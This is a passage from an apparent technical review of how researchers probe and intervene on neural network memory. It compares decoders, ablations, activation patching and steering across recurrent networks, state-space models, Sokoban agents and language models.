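A network can also tolerate more interference than a probe's target allows. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) shows that if the keys and values of $K$ pairs are each linearly independent, a matrix that returns every value exactly must have rank at least $K$. This requirement does not apply when the network only has to choose the closest candidate. One construction cited in the paper stores roughly $md$ associations in a matrix of rank $m$. A network could therefore answer every question correctly even if its memory returns poor copies of the values.

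### Codes that no weighted sum can read

Key-based storage is a version of the XOR problem, the earlier example in which a probe has to tell whether two units agree. Suppose one unit holds a one-number key, a random sign $b$ that changes from sequence to sequence. The other holds the memory's only entry, $bx$, where the content $x$ is +1 or −1. The units agree exactly when $x$ is +1.

A probe that can use products of pairs of units reads this code perfectly, but a code can always be more complicated. If three units hold $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_1b_2x$, the probe needs the product of all three, and products of pairs don't help. So when a nonlinear probe scores at chance, the result rules out only the kinds of code that the probe can read. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that ridge regression can also miss some linear codes.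 This happens when the content lies in directions that vary little, because reading them takes large weights, which ridge regression penalizes.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes choosing a family of nonlinear probes that is equally capable on any two networks that do the same computation but whose hidden units are stretched, rotated or shifted relative to each other. Quadratic functions meet this condition because a quadratic function of the transformed units is also a quadratic function of the original ones. A ridge penalty breaks the exact equivalence because it depends on the scale of the units.

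Trained networks sometimes learn codes that standard probes fail to decode. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. They fitted several probes to the hidden state at the end of the input. The table gives the accuracy of the networks and of the probes, averaged over five runs.

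| Hidden units | Network | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Specially designed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The smallest networks repeated nearly every sequence, yet the linear probe and the ordinary neural network both failed almost completely to decode the sequences from memory. Csordás and colleagues found that these GRUs store all the symbols in the same directions but at different sizes. In their simplified model, the first symbol's vector has size 1, the second 0.4, the third 0.16, and so on. The output layer picks out the symbol with the largest vector. When the network receives that symbol as its next input, it subtracts the symbol's vector from the memory, which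 leaves the second symbol's vector as the largest. The specially designed probe copies this procedure.

To check that the networks really used this code, the researchers subtracted one symbol from the hidden state at the size for its position and added another at the same size. The 64-unit networks then produced the correctly altered sequence 87% of the time. The code also depended on the networks receiving their own output as input. Networks of the same size without this feedback still solved the task, and a linear probe read their states with 0.89 accuracy.

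A linear probe may still find some of the stored content despite the score of 0.01. The scores presumably count only completely correct sequences, since guessing a single symbol would succeed 3% of the time. In the simplified model, suppose that nine different symbols have perpendicular vectors of equal length. The best linear decoder for any position then ranks the symbols in the same order, from first to ninth. It never ranks the second to ninth symbols first, but its average ranking score is 0.86. A researcher who used only the ranking score would miss how unusual the code is.

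It is unclear how common such codes are. They appeared only in the small networks, and they suit a task that retrieves items in order. A network that has to answer any of six questions about a story can't remove five names to reach the sixth, and Csordás and colleagues say the code can't support arbitrary access.

### Codes that change over time

A network can also keep an item in memory while changing how it represents that item. Suppose a number $x$ lies along one direction in a plane of the hidden state, and each step rotates the plane by 10 degrees. A probe fitted at the first step returns $x\cos(10°\tau)$ after $\tau$ more steps, which is zero after nine steps and $-x$ after 18. The state still contains $x$, and a new probe fitted at any one step would recover it perfectly. A single probe fitted to recordings from a whole turn would fail to recover $x$, because the positive and negative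 readings cancel.

Neuroscientists test whether a code changes over time by fitting a decoder at each moment and scoring it at every other moment. A stable code gives high scores for all pairs of moments, while a changing code gives high scores only when the two moments are close together. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* found a code that generalised over time but also had clearly dynamic periods. In *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026), a decoder fitted one second before the onset of a speech unit failed one second after the onset, even though the brain was still processing the same unit. The paper suggests that a changing code helps keep successive sounds apart.

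Further training can change the code too. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained a recurrent network on 18 tasks, one after another. Its performance stayed stable while its hidden states drifted. Across a gap of 17 tasks, the similarity of individual units' activity over time fell to about 0.43. A probe fitted to an early version of such a network could fail on a later version whose memory is just as good.

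The same problem arises when a researcher compares two conditions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated drone that an LSTM steers through moving traffic. The drone's sensors work only intermittently, so the LSTM needs memory. In some flights, a supervisor temporarily takes over the steering. During this interruption, the LSTM keeps updating its memory, but the drone no longer follows its commands. The researchers wanted to know whether the interruption damages the memory.

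They ran pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and random seed, and interrupted one flight in each pair. They then fitted ridge probes to the LSTM's 64-number hidden state in uninterrupted flights from 250 seeds and tested them on 250 others. The score, 1 minus the mean squared error on standardised targets, was 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's current position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft. For the same quantities 30 steps earlier, it was 0.55 to 0.64.

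If these probes do worse on interrupted flights, the memory may have lost information or may have changed its code. Let $D_{RI}$ be the score of a probe fitted to uninterrupted (reference) flights and tested on interrupted ones, with the other subscripts working the same way. The drop then splits into two parts:

$$D_{RR} - D_{RI} = (D_{RR} - D_{II}) + (D_{II} - D_{RI})$$

The first part is the loss that remains when each kind of flight has its own probe. The second is the further drop from using a probe fitted to the other kind of flight, which measures the shift in the code. If the scores were $D_{RR} = 0.80$, $D_{RI} = 0.50$ and $D_{II} = 0.72$, the total drop of 0.30 would consist of a loss of 0.08 and a shift of 0.22.

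Conrad and colleagues report the first part as the "within-arm gap". They also use a "corrected gap", which is the reference probe's drop minus the error due to the shift. If they measure that error against a probe fitted to interrupted flights, the two gaps are the same quantity. The corrected gaps were mostly positive, so a shift in the code does not explain the whole drop. They were largest for the drone's next action and for past events. They were generally smaller for current events, which makes sense because new observations can replace what the memory has lost about the present.

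The interruption caused failures more often in flights with larger gaps. It turned a successful flight into a failure 39% of the time in the quarter of flights with the smallest gaps and 54% of the time in the quarter with the largest. This relationship held after the researchers controlled for the drone's displacement, its heading error and the distance to the nearest aircraft at the handover.

They also copied the LSTM's hidden and cell states from an interrupted flight into its uninterrupted partner at handover, and collisions rose by 4.6%. This shows that the state affects how the drone flies, but not that the interruption degraded the state, because even a perfect record of the interrupted flight could mislead a drone in a different position.

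Resetting the memory at the handover led to more collisions than keeping the interrupted memory, which also suggests that much of the content survived. The probes read only the hidden state, but content in the cell state accounted for the largest part of the difference in steering commands. Conrad and colleagues caution that lower decodability need not mean irreversible loss, and they recommend trying nonlinear probes next.

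### Near-perfect recall and unreadable memory

The sharpest conflict between a probe and a network's behaviour comes from *Constant-Memory Recall*. Samuel Larson trained a small variant of DeltaNet to remember 32 new word pairs per sequence. Each sequence links 32 words in a random cycle, and the network must name the word that follows a given one. The network has two blocks, each with a 64 by 64 memory matrix. Its keys mix a learned vector with a fixed random vector for each word.

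When choosing among the 32 words in the sequence, the network was right 99.95% of the time on average over three training runs. It remained at least 99.8% accurate when filler stretched the text before the query to 1,798 tokens. It answered from the saved matrices and the words of the query, without rereading the pairs, so by the argument from success the matrices must hold the links. (A test with 48 pairs stayed near chance, but that network had a quarter of the training.)

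Setting the first block's matrix to zero before the query reduced accuracy to 3.39%, 0.12% and 0.02% in the three runs, compared with about 3% for guessing. In the two runs with lower accuracy, the network may have fallen back on naming the word in the query, which is one of the 32 candidates but never the right answer. Setting the second block's matrix to zero left accuracy at 99.5% or higher, so recall depends on the first matrix.

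Larson then fitted ridge probes on 24,576 new examples to predict the vector of the right answer, and tested them on 4,096 queries. The probes' input was a matrix multiplied by a query, so they did not have to handle changing keys on their own. As a control, he fitted the same probes to shuffled answers.

| What the probe reads | Cosine similarity | With shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix, query from the first block's pathway | 0.118 | 0.112 |
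| Second matrix, query computed from the word embeddings | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| Second matrix, query recorded during the full run | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Hidden state just before the output layer | 0.894 | 0.094 |

The matrix that recall depends on scored almost the same as shuffled answers, and the matrix that recall does not need scored slightly higher. Larson ran the same test on a network with a vector memory that had not learned the task. The probe of its first block scored 0.113, close to the 0.118 for the successful network's first matrix. The probe therefore could not distinguish a memory that supports near-perfect recall from one that supports none.

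The high score before the output layer is unsurprising, because by then the network has retrieved the answer, which must be in a form that the output layer can extract with a weighted sum. The score shows that the answer is present there, but not how the matrices stored it.

Larson cautions that these figures come from a separate calibration network, trained for the same number of steps as the main ones, and that he chose $\lambda$ on the examples used for testing. For the three main networks, he reports only the probe of the final hidden state. It exceeded a cosine similarity of 0.9, also the threshold for successful recovery from the matrices, on 69%, 77% and 95% of queries. He concludes that the failure does not rule out other linear readouts or show that the storage is nonlinear.

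The matrix probes may have been unable to reach the standard of 0.9 cosine similarity. Each matrix reading has 64 numbers, while the network's word vectors appear to have 256. If those vectors are the targets and are spread evenly over all 256 dimensions, a linear map from 64 numbers can capture only a quarter of their squared length, which limits the cosine similarity to about 0.5. This limit would explain why no probe met the standard, but not why the first matrix scored only 0.118.

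That score may be low because the query used to read the first matrix differs from the one the network uses when it answers. Another possible reason is that the layers after the first matrix convert its reading into the answer nonlinearly. Recording the first block's queries during a full run would test the first explanation, and fitting a small neural network to the same readings would help test the second. Ranking the 32 words by similarity to the probe's prediction would also be fairer than requiring a cosine similarity of 0.9, since the network only had to choose among those 32.

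## Whether the network uses what the decoder finds

A network can also answer wrongly even when a probe decodes the right answer from its memory. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, by Keston Aquino-Michaels (July 2026), reports this for one-block mLSTMs with about 78,000 parameters, trained on a noisy recall task. Each sequence has 512 symbols, of which 80% are distractors scattered among key-value pairs. When a key reappears as a query, the network must give the value that followed it earlier.

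Training runs on this task either succeed or fail, with little in between. Accuracy stays near 3%, the chance level, for hundreds or thousands of steps, then in some runs jumps to 90% or more. With the standard design, 3 of 16 runs solved the task. Aquino-Michaels also trained a variant that orthogonalises the read, meaning that it evens out the strengths of the memory matrix's directions each time the network reads it. Nine of its 16 runs succeeded. Together, the two designs gave 12 successful and 20 failed networks to compare.

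To test whether a pair was in memory, Aquino-Michaels multiplied the key vector $k_u$ that the network had computed when it wrote the pair by the memory matrix $C_t$ at the time of the query. A ridge decoder then predicted the value from $k_u^T C_t$. As a control, he repeated this with the key of a different pair from the same sequence.

| Networks | Number | Queries answered correctly | Values decoded, right key | Values decoded, wrong key |
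|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, failed | 13 | about 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| Orthogonalised read, failed | 7 | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| Standard, successful | 3 | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| Orthogonalised read, successful | 9 | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

The failed networks answered few queries correctly, yet the probe identified about half of the values. The wrong-key scores show that the probe learned more than which values appeared in the sequence. The successful standard networks answered more queries than the probe could decode, so the probe probably misses some of what they store.

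Aquino-Michaels concludes that the failed networks had stored much of the content but had not learned to read it out. His other experiments support this. Improving how the network writes, with a delta-rule update, kept the memory matrix much better conditioned, but only 2 of 16 runs succeeded. Changes to the read helped more. The orthogonalised read was unnecessary once a network had learned the task. When he phased it out late in training, 12 of 16 runs ended as ordinary mLSTMs with at least 95% accuracy.

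### What the wrong-key control leaves open

The wrong-key control can't rule out that the decoded values come from the key rather than the matrix. The decoding works only with the key vector from the position of the value symbol, and the mLSTM blends neighbouring symbols before it computes its keys, so that key vector already depends on the value. If the matrices of different sequences have enough in common, multiplying the key by one of them could pass the value on to the probe even if the matrix held nothing about the pair. A wrong key would then carry the wrong value and score poorly, as it did in the control. Multiplying the right key by the matrix from another sequence would test this. If the probe still identified the value, the key must have supplied it.

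The researcher also gives the probe the stored key, which identifies the pair to look up, whereas the network has to compute a matching query from the key symbol. If the stored key depends heavily on the value, the network may be unable to compute a good match, and its failure to retrieve the value would be partly due to how it forms its stored keys.

The natural test is to give a failed network the right query and see whether it recovers. Aquino-Michaels replaced the query with the stored key during a full run, but this reduced the accuracy of successful networks from 93–97% to 19–40%. Because the substitution breaks working networks, it can't show why the others fail. The readout explanation is plausible, but the 52.3% alone doesn't establish it.

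### Ways to change a memory

To test whether a network uses its stored content, a researcher has to change that content and see what happens to the output. The simplest change is to set a component to zero, as *Constant-Memory Recall* did with its matrices. But zero can be an extreme value. If a unit normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 may make later layers fail even if the network doesn't use what the unit stores. Replacing the component with its average, or with its value from another sequence, usually disrupts the network less. Zeroing can also miss content that the network uses. If the poet's name is in both the hidden state and the slot buffer, erasing one copy may leave the answer unchanged.

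Another method, activation patching, copies a component from one run into another. Suppose the poet is Chris in one story and Dana in the other. If copying the memory from Dana's story into Chris's just before "qpoet" changes the answer to "dana", something in the copied memory determines the answer. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because the method predicts a particular wrong answer. However, copying the whole memory can't show which of its contents mattered.

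Copying only part of a state is more precise but can create combinations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that for almost any region of natural states, except a box aligned with the axes, enough of these swaps will produce a state outside the region.

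A third approach is to remove the content that the probe found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the representations of the language model BERT and measured the effect on its word predictions. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it. For a probe with a single weight vector $w$, the simplest removal is

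$$h' = h - \frac{w^T h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Removing a probe's weight direction from the network's state makes that probe's output constant, but a new probe may still decode some of the content. Suppose one unit holds $x + n$ and a second holds $n$, where $x$ is the content, $n$ is unrelated to it, and both have variance 1. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first and recovers $x$ exactly. Removing its weight direction leaves $x/2 + n$ in both units, and a new probe can still explain 20% of the variance in $x$. Setting the first unit to zero would remove $x$ completely, because only that unit contains it. Removing the weight direction can fail because it may differ from the direction in which the content changes the state.

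Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Decodability is Not Causality* that removing the decoded content should also leave other content intact. This would be difficult for the hidden states in the coffee-shop study. A decoder for a 50-number name can have 50 independent weight directions, and removing them all from a 50-unit hidden state would leave nothing. With larger hidden states, a researcher can remove as many random directions as the decoder has, as a control.

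A researcher can also shift the network's state in a chosen direction, for instance by adding the probe's weights for a different answer. If the output changes to match that answer, the network responds to that direction. But a large shift may produce the answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, and even a small one can disrupt the network's behaviour in general. Testing shifts of the same size in random directions helps to control for disruption.

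### States the network never visits

A successful intervention can still mislead researchers about how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network chooses class A if the sum of their outputs is positive, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, a researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average states.

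| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states produce the answer A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. The first result is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

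Grant and colleagues propose moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In their example this removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. But the check is too strict, because it also rejects the second altered state, which used unit 1 just as a natural A state does. Both altered states move to the same point, the average of the two A states, where all three units output zero. An average of natural states isn't necessarily one the network visits. Looking at which units become active distinguishes the two cases better.

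In an extension of the example, the same altered state gives the expected answer in one context and an unrelated class C in another, so a researcher who tested only the first context would miss the unrelated answer. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods, applied to real models, produced altered states that differed from natural ones. They caution that this difference alone does not make the methods' conclusions wrong. For example, a change in a direction that later layers don't use can't affect the output.

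Researchers disagree about how often hidden routes matter in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that patching can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway, and a reply that questions how common this is. The paper adds such pathways to real models in a form that has no effect on the test prompts. Because the researchers know which interventions give the right answer by the wrong mechanism, they can score methods for detecting those interventions.

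### Singular and plural in an LSTM

In an early study, *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) combined probes and interventions to study how an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model should prefer "suggests" to "suggest". Agreement is harder when a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb.

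Giulianelli and colleagues fitted probes to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's state after each word. In the upper layer's cell state, average accuracy was 91% for sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb and 65% where it preferred the wrong one. They also fitted separate probes for each position in sentences with a misleading noun three words after the subject. When the LSTM went on to choose the wrong verb, accuracy fell below chance after that noun. A score below chance suggests that the state then contains the wrong number, presumably that of the misleading noun, although Giulianelli and colleagues write that it contains no number information.

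This match between probe errors and network errors suggests that the network uses the information, but difficult sentences could also cause both kinds of error. To test use directly, the researchers paused the LSTM after the subject and shifted its hidden and cell states slightly, so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct grammatical number. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. The change also carried forward to later words and to the gates, which the researchers had not altered. The LSTM's predictions of other words stayed much the same.

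The effect is smaller than those percentages suggest. The test set has 41 ordinary sentences and nine nonsense versions of each. Correct answers rose from 32 to 35 on the ordinary sentences and from 261 to 279 on the nonsense ones. The study didn't compare these shifts with random ones of the same size. It also didn't test whether pushing the state towards the wrong grammatical number lowers accuracy, as it should. Because the correct answer determined the direction of each shift, the method can only improve a model on sentences whose answer is already known.

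*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) found a different pattern in a network that restored missing word endings in Basque. Using small neural networks as probes, it reports that the network's state largely encoded the necessary information even when the network predicted the wrong ending. These errors look more like failures to use information than to store it, though the probes had two hidden layers and may have computed part of the answer themselves.

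### Memory in activity and in synapses

The networks in *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2019) can hold an item in the strengths of their connections, which change briefly after use, as in the spiking-neuron model of Pals and colleagues. Masse and colleagues found that this synaptic memory can be enough if the delay is short, but persistent activity tended to emerge when the task required the network to manipulate the item as well as keep it.

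If probes can decode the item from both the network's activities and its connection strengths, decoding can't show which one the network relies on. Researchers can test this by swapping either the activities or the connection strengths between trials just before the response. If the network relies on its connections, swapping their strengths should disrupt the response, while swapping the activities should do little harm. The swapped values all occurred naturally, but the combination of one trial's activities with another's connection strengths may not have.

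### Plans in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most thorough studies to combine probing with intervention. It examines whether an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, plans ahead despite being trained without an explicit model of the game. The agent has three layers of an LSTM variant whose cell state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares.

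The researchers fitted two linear probes to those 32 numbers. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the other predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Probes on the cell state did far better than the same probes on the visible board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

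Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's route. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the solution, and added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the cell state at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the desired direction. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length.

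| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random ones, so the agent responds to the directions the probes found. But random vectors succeeded about 30% of the time in most cases, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the squares on the short route. Results also varied widely between random vectors. The clearest evidence is for the third layer, where random vectors rarely changed a box's route.

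These experiments show that the decoded plan influences behaviour, but not how the network constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly explain this for a similar Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found that particular channels of the hidden state encode future moves, and that the weights connecting these channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

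### Storage and gating in Mamba

In their October 2026 study of Mamba, Yarden and colleagues used probes to decide where to intervene. The prompt named the person to look up before the list began, yet the models often failed to give the right phone number. Flagging the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long lists. Because the flag also made the stored content easier to decode, the researchers suspected a problem with writing to memory and examined the gates that control writing rather than the mechanism that reads the answer.

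Copying gate values from the flagged run into the unflagged one nearly closed the gap in accuracy, and the reverse swap lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. Testing both directions helps rule out general disruption, which could explain a loss but hardly a gain. Simply multiplying the unflagged gate values by a constant raised accuracy to nearly 100% or lowered it to nearly zero, depending on the constant.

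The researchers then asked why the gates were wrong without the flag. They fitted probes to predict whether an entry was the relevant one from the model's representation of the last digit in each layer. With the flag, the probes could decode this within one or two layers. Without it, their accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the gate values took several more to reflect whether the entry was relevant. Copying gates in more and more layers showed that the important ones were in the early and middle layers, including some layers before the gate values reflected relevance.

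In those layers, the probe could decode relevance, but the gates did not yet use it properly. Each gate is essentially a linear function of the representation that the probe read, so the probe's success indicates that suitable gate weights exist, but training had produced different ones.

The gate experiments don't fully isolate the effect of the recurrent state. Changing a gate alters both what a layer stores and the output it passes to the next layer for the same token, and either change could improve the answer. The state probes also used a version of the task with professions instead of phone numbers. Copying the recurrent state just after the relevant entry would test the role of storage more directly. Probing the state again after changing the gates would show whether the number had become easier to decode.

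### Dissociations outside recurrent networks

Other architectures show the same gap between decoding and use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts shapes in an image and represents each image patch with a vector called a token. They ran the network on images with one and two shapes, then copied the shared shape's token from one run into the other. In the middle layers, this changed the predicted count to match the image the token came from, although probes could decode the count only weakly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token had no effect.

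The second result follows partly from the design. Such classifiers normally take their answer from the classification token, so information in the other tokens has little chance of affecting it near the end of the network. The first result is more surprising, but with three or four shapes, copying a token often moved the prediction only part of the way towards the other image's count. The tokens may therefore pass on partial information that the network combines elsewhere.

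Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe that uses the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned features, and removed 16 features at a time. Removing the features most aligned with the probe's weights changed the model's true-or-false answer for 6.1% of statements, compared with 0.8% for random features. Removing those that contributed most to the probe's output changed 17.6% of answers, close to the 18.1% from removing the probe's whole direction. The probe's direction therefore affected the model's answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered, because a large weight on a rarely active feature makes little difference.

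*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between decoding accuracy and the effect of intervening varied greatly between models. The researchers decoded facts such as which group an animal belongs to, then pushed the model's state towards a different group. For organisms, decoding accuracy was 0.90 in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.80 in Qwen3 14B, but the push changed Llama's preference in 65% of cases and Qwen's in only 12%. Since the researchers included only facts that the models knew, Qwen must have used some representation of them. The low figure shows that this intervention usually failed, but it doesn't show that Qwen ignored the decoded information.

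Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, give a condition under which a probe does prove that a model leaves information unused. Let $V$ be the right answer, $H$ the model's state, $Y$ the model's answer, and $f(H)$ the probe's prediction. If $I$ measures the information that one variable carries about another, then

$$I(V;H) - I(V;Y) \geq I(V;f(H)) - I(V;Y)$$

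because a prediction computed from the state can't contain more information about the answer than the state does. A probe that is more informative than the model's own output therefore proves that some available information did not reach the output. In one test, Qwen2.5-3B had to recall a value after 256 words or word fragments of filler. On questions where it chose the wrong candidate, a linear probe identified the right one 74% of the time, with chance at 2%.

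The inequality applies only when the probe works from the state alone. In the mLSTM study, the probe also received the stored key, so its 52.3% can't be compared with the failed networks' accuracy in this way. A probe that received only the memory and the query symbol would meet the condition.

### The case for probing first

Even if only interventions can establish use, probes help researchers choose which interventions to make. A memory can have thousands of entries, and without a probe a researcher would have to guess which ones to change, when, and in what direction. Bush and colleagues took both the locations and the vectors for their interventions from probes. Giulianelli and colleagues changed the LSTM's state at the subject because their probes showed that its errors often began there, well before the misleading noun.

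Probing also usually takes little computing. One set of recordings can be used to test many targets, while each intervention needs another run of the network. Aquino-Michaels estimates that his whole study cost about $120 in computing, and measuring the networks' internal states did not alter their training. Larger memories take more computing to probe. The state probes for Mamba, for example, had about 21 million weights per layer, but fitting them was still far less work than training the model.

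Probes can help resolve ambiguous results from interventions. Huang and Chang point out that patching can show that a token affects the answer without showing whether it carries the answer or only an intermediate signal. An intervention may also have no effect because the network holds a second copy of the content elsewhere, and probing the other components is a quick way to check for a copy.

Some questions about storage can't be answered from behaviour. A network that answers at chance may have stored nothing, or it may have stored the right content and failed to retrieve it, and these faults call for different changes to its training. In another case, Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans that the probes decoded became steadily more accurate over those rounds, even though the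 agent wasn't moving.
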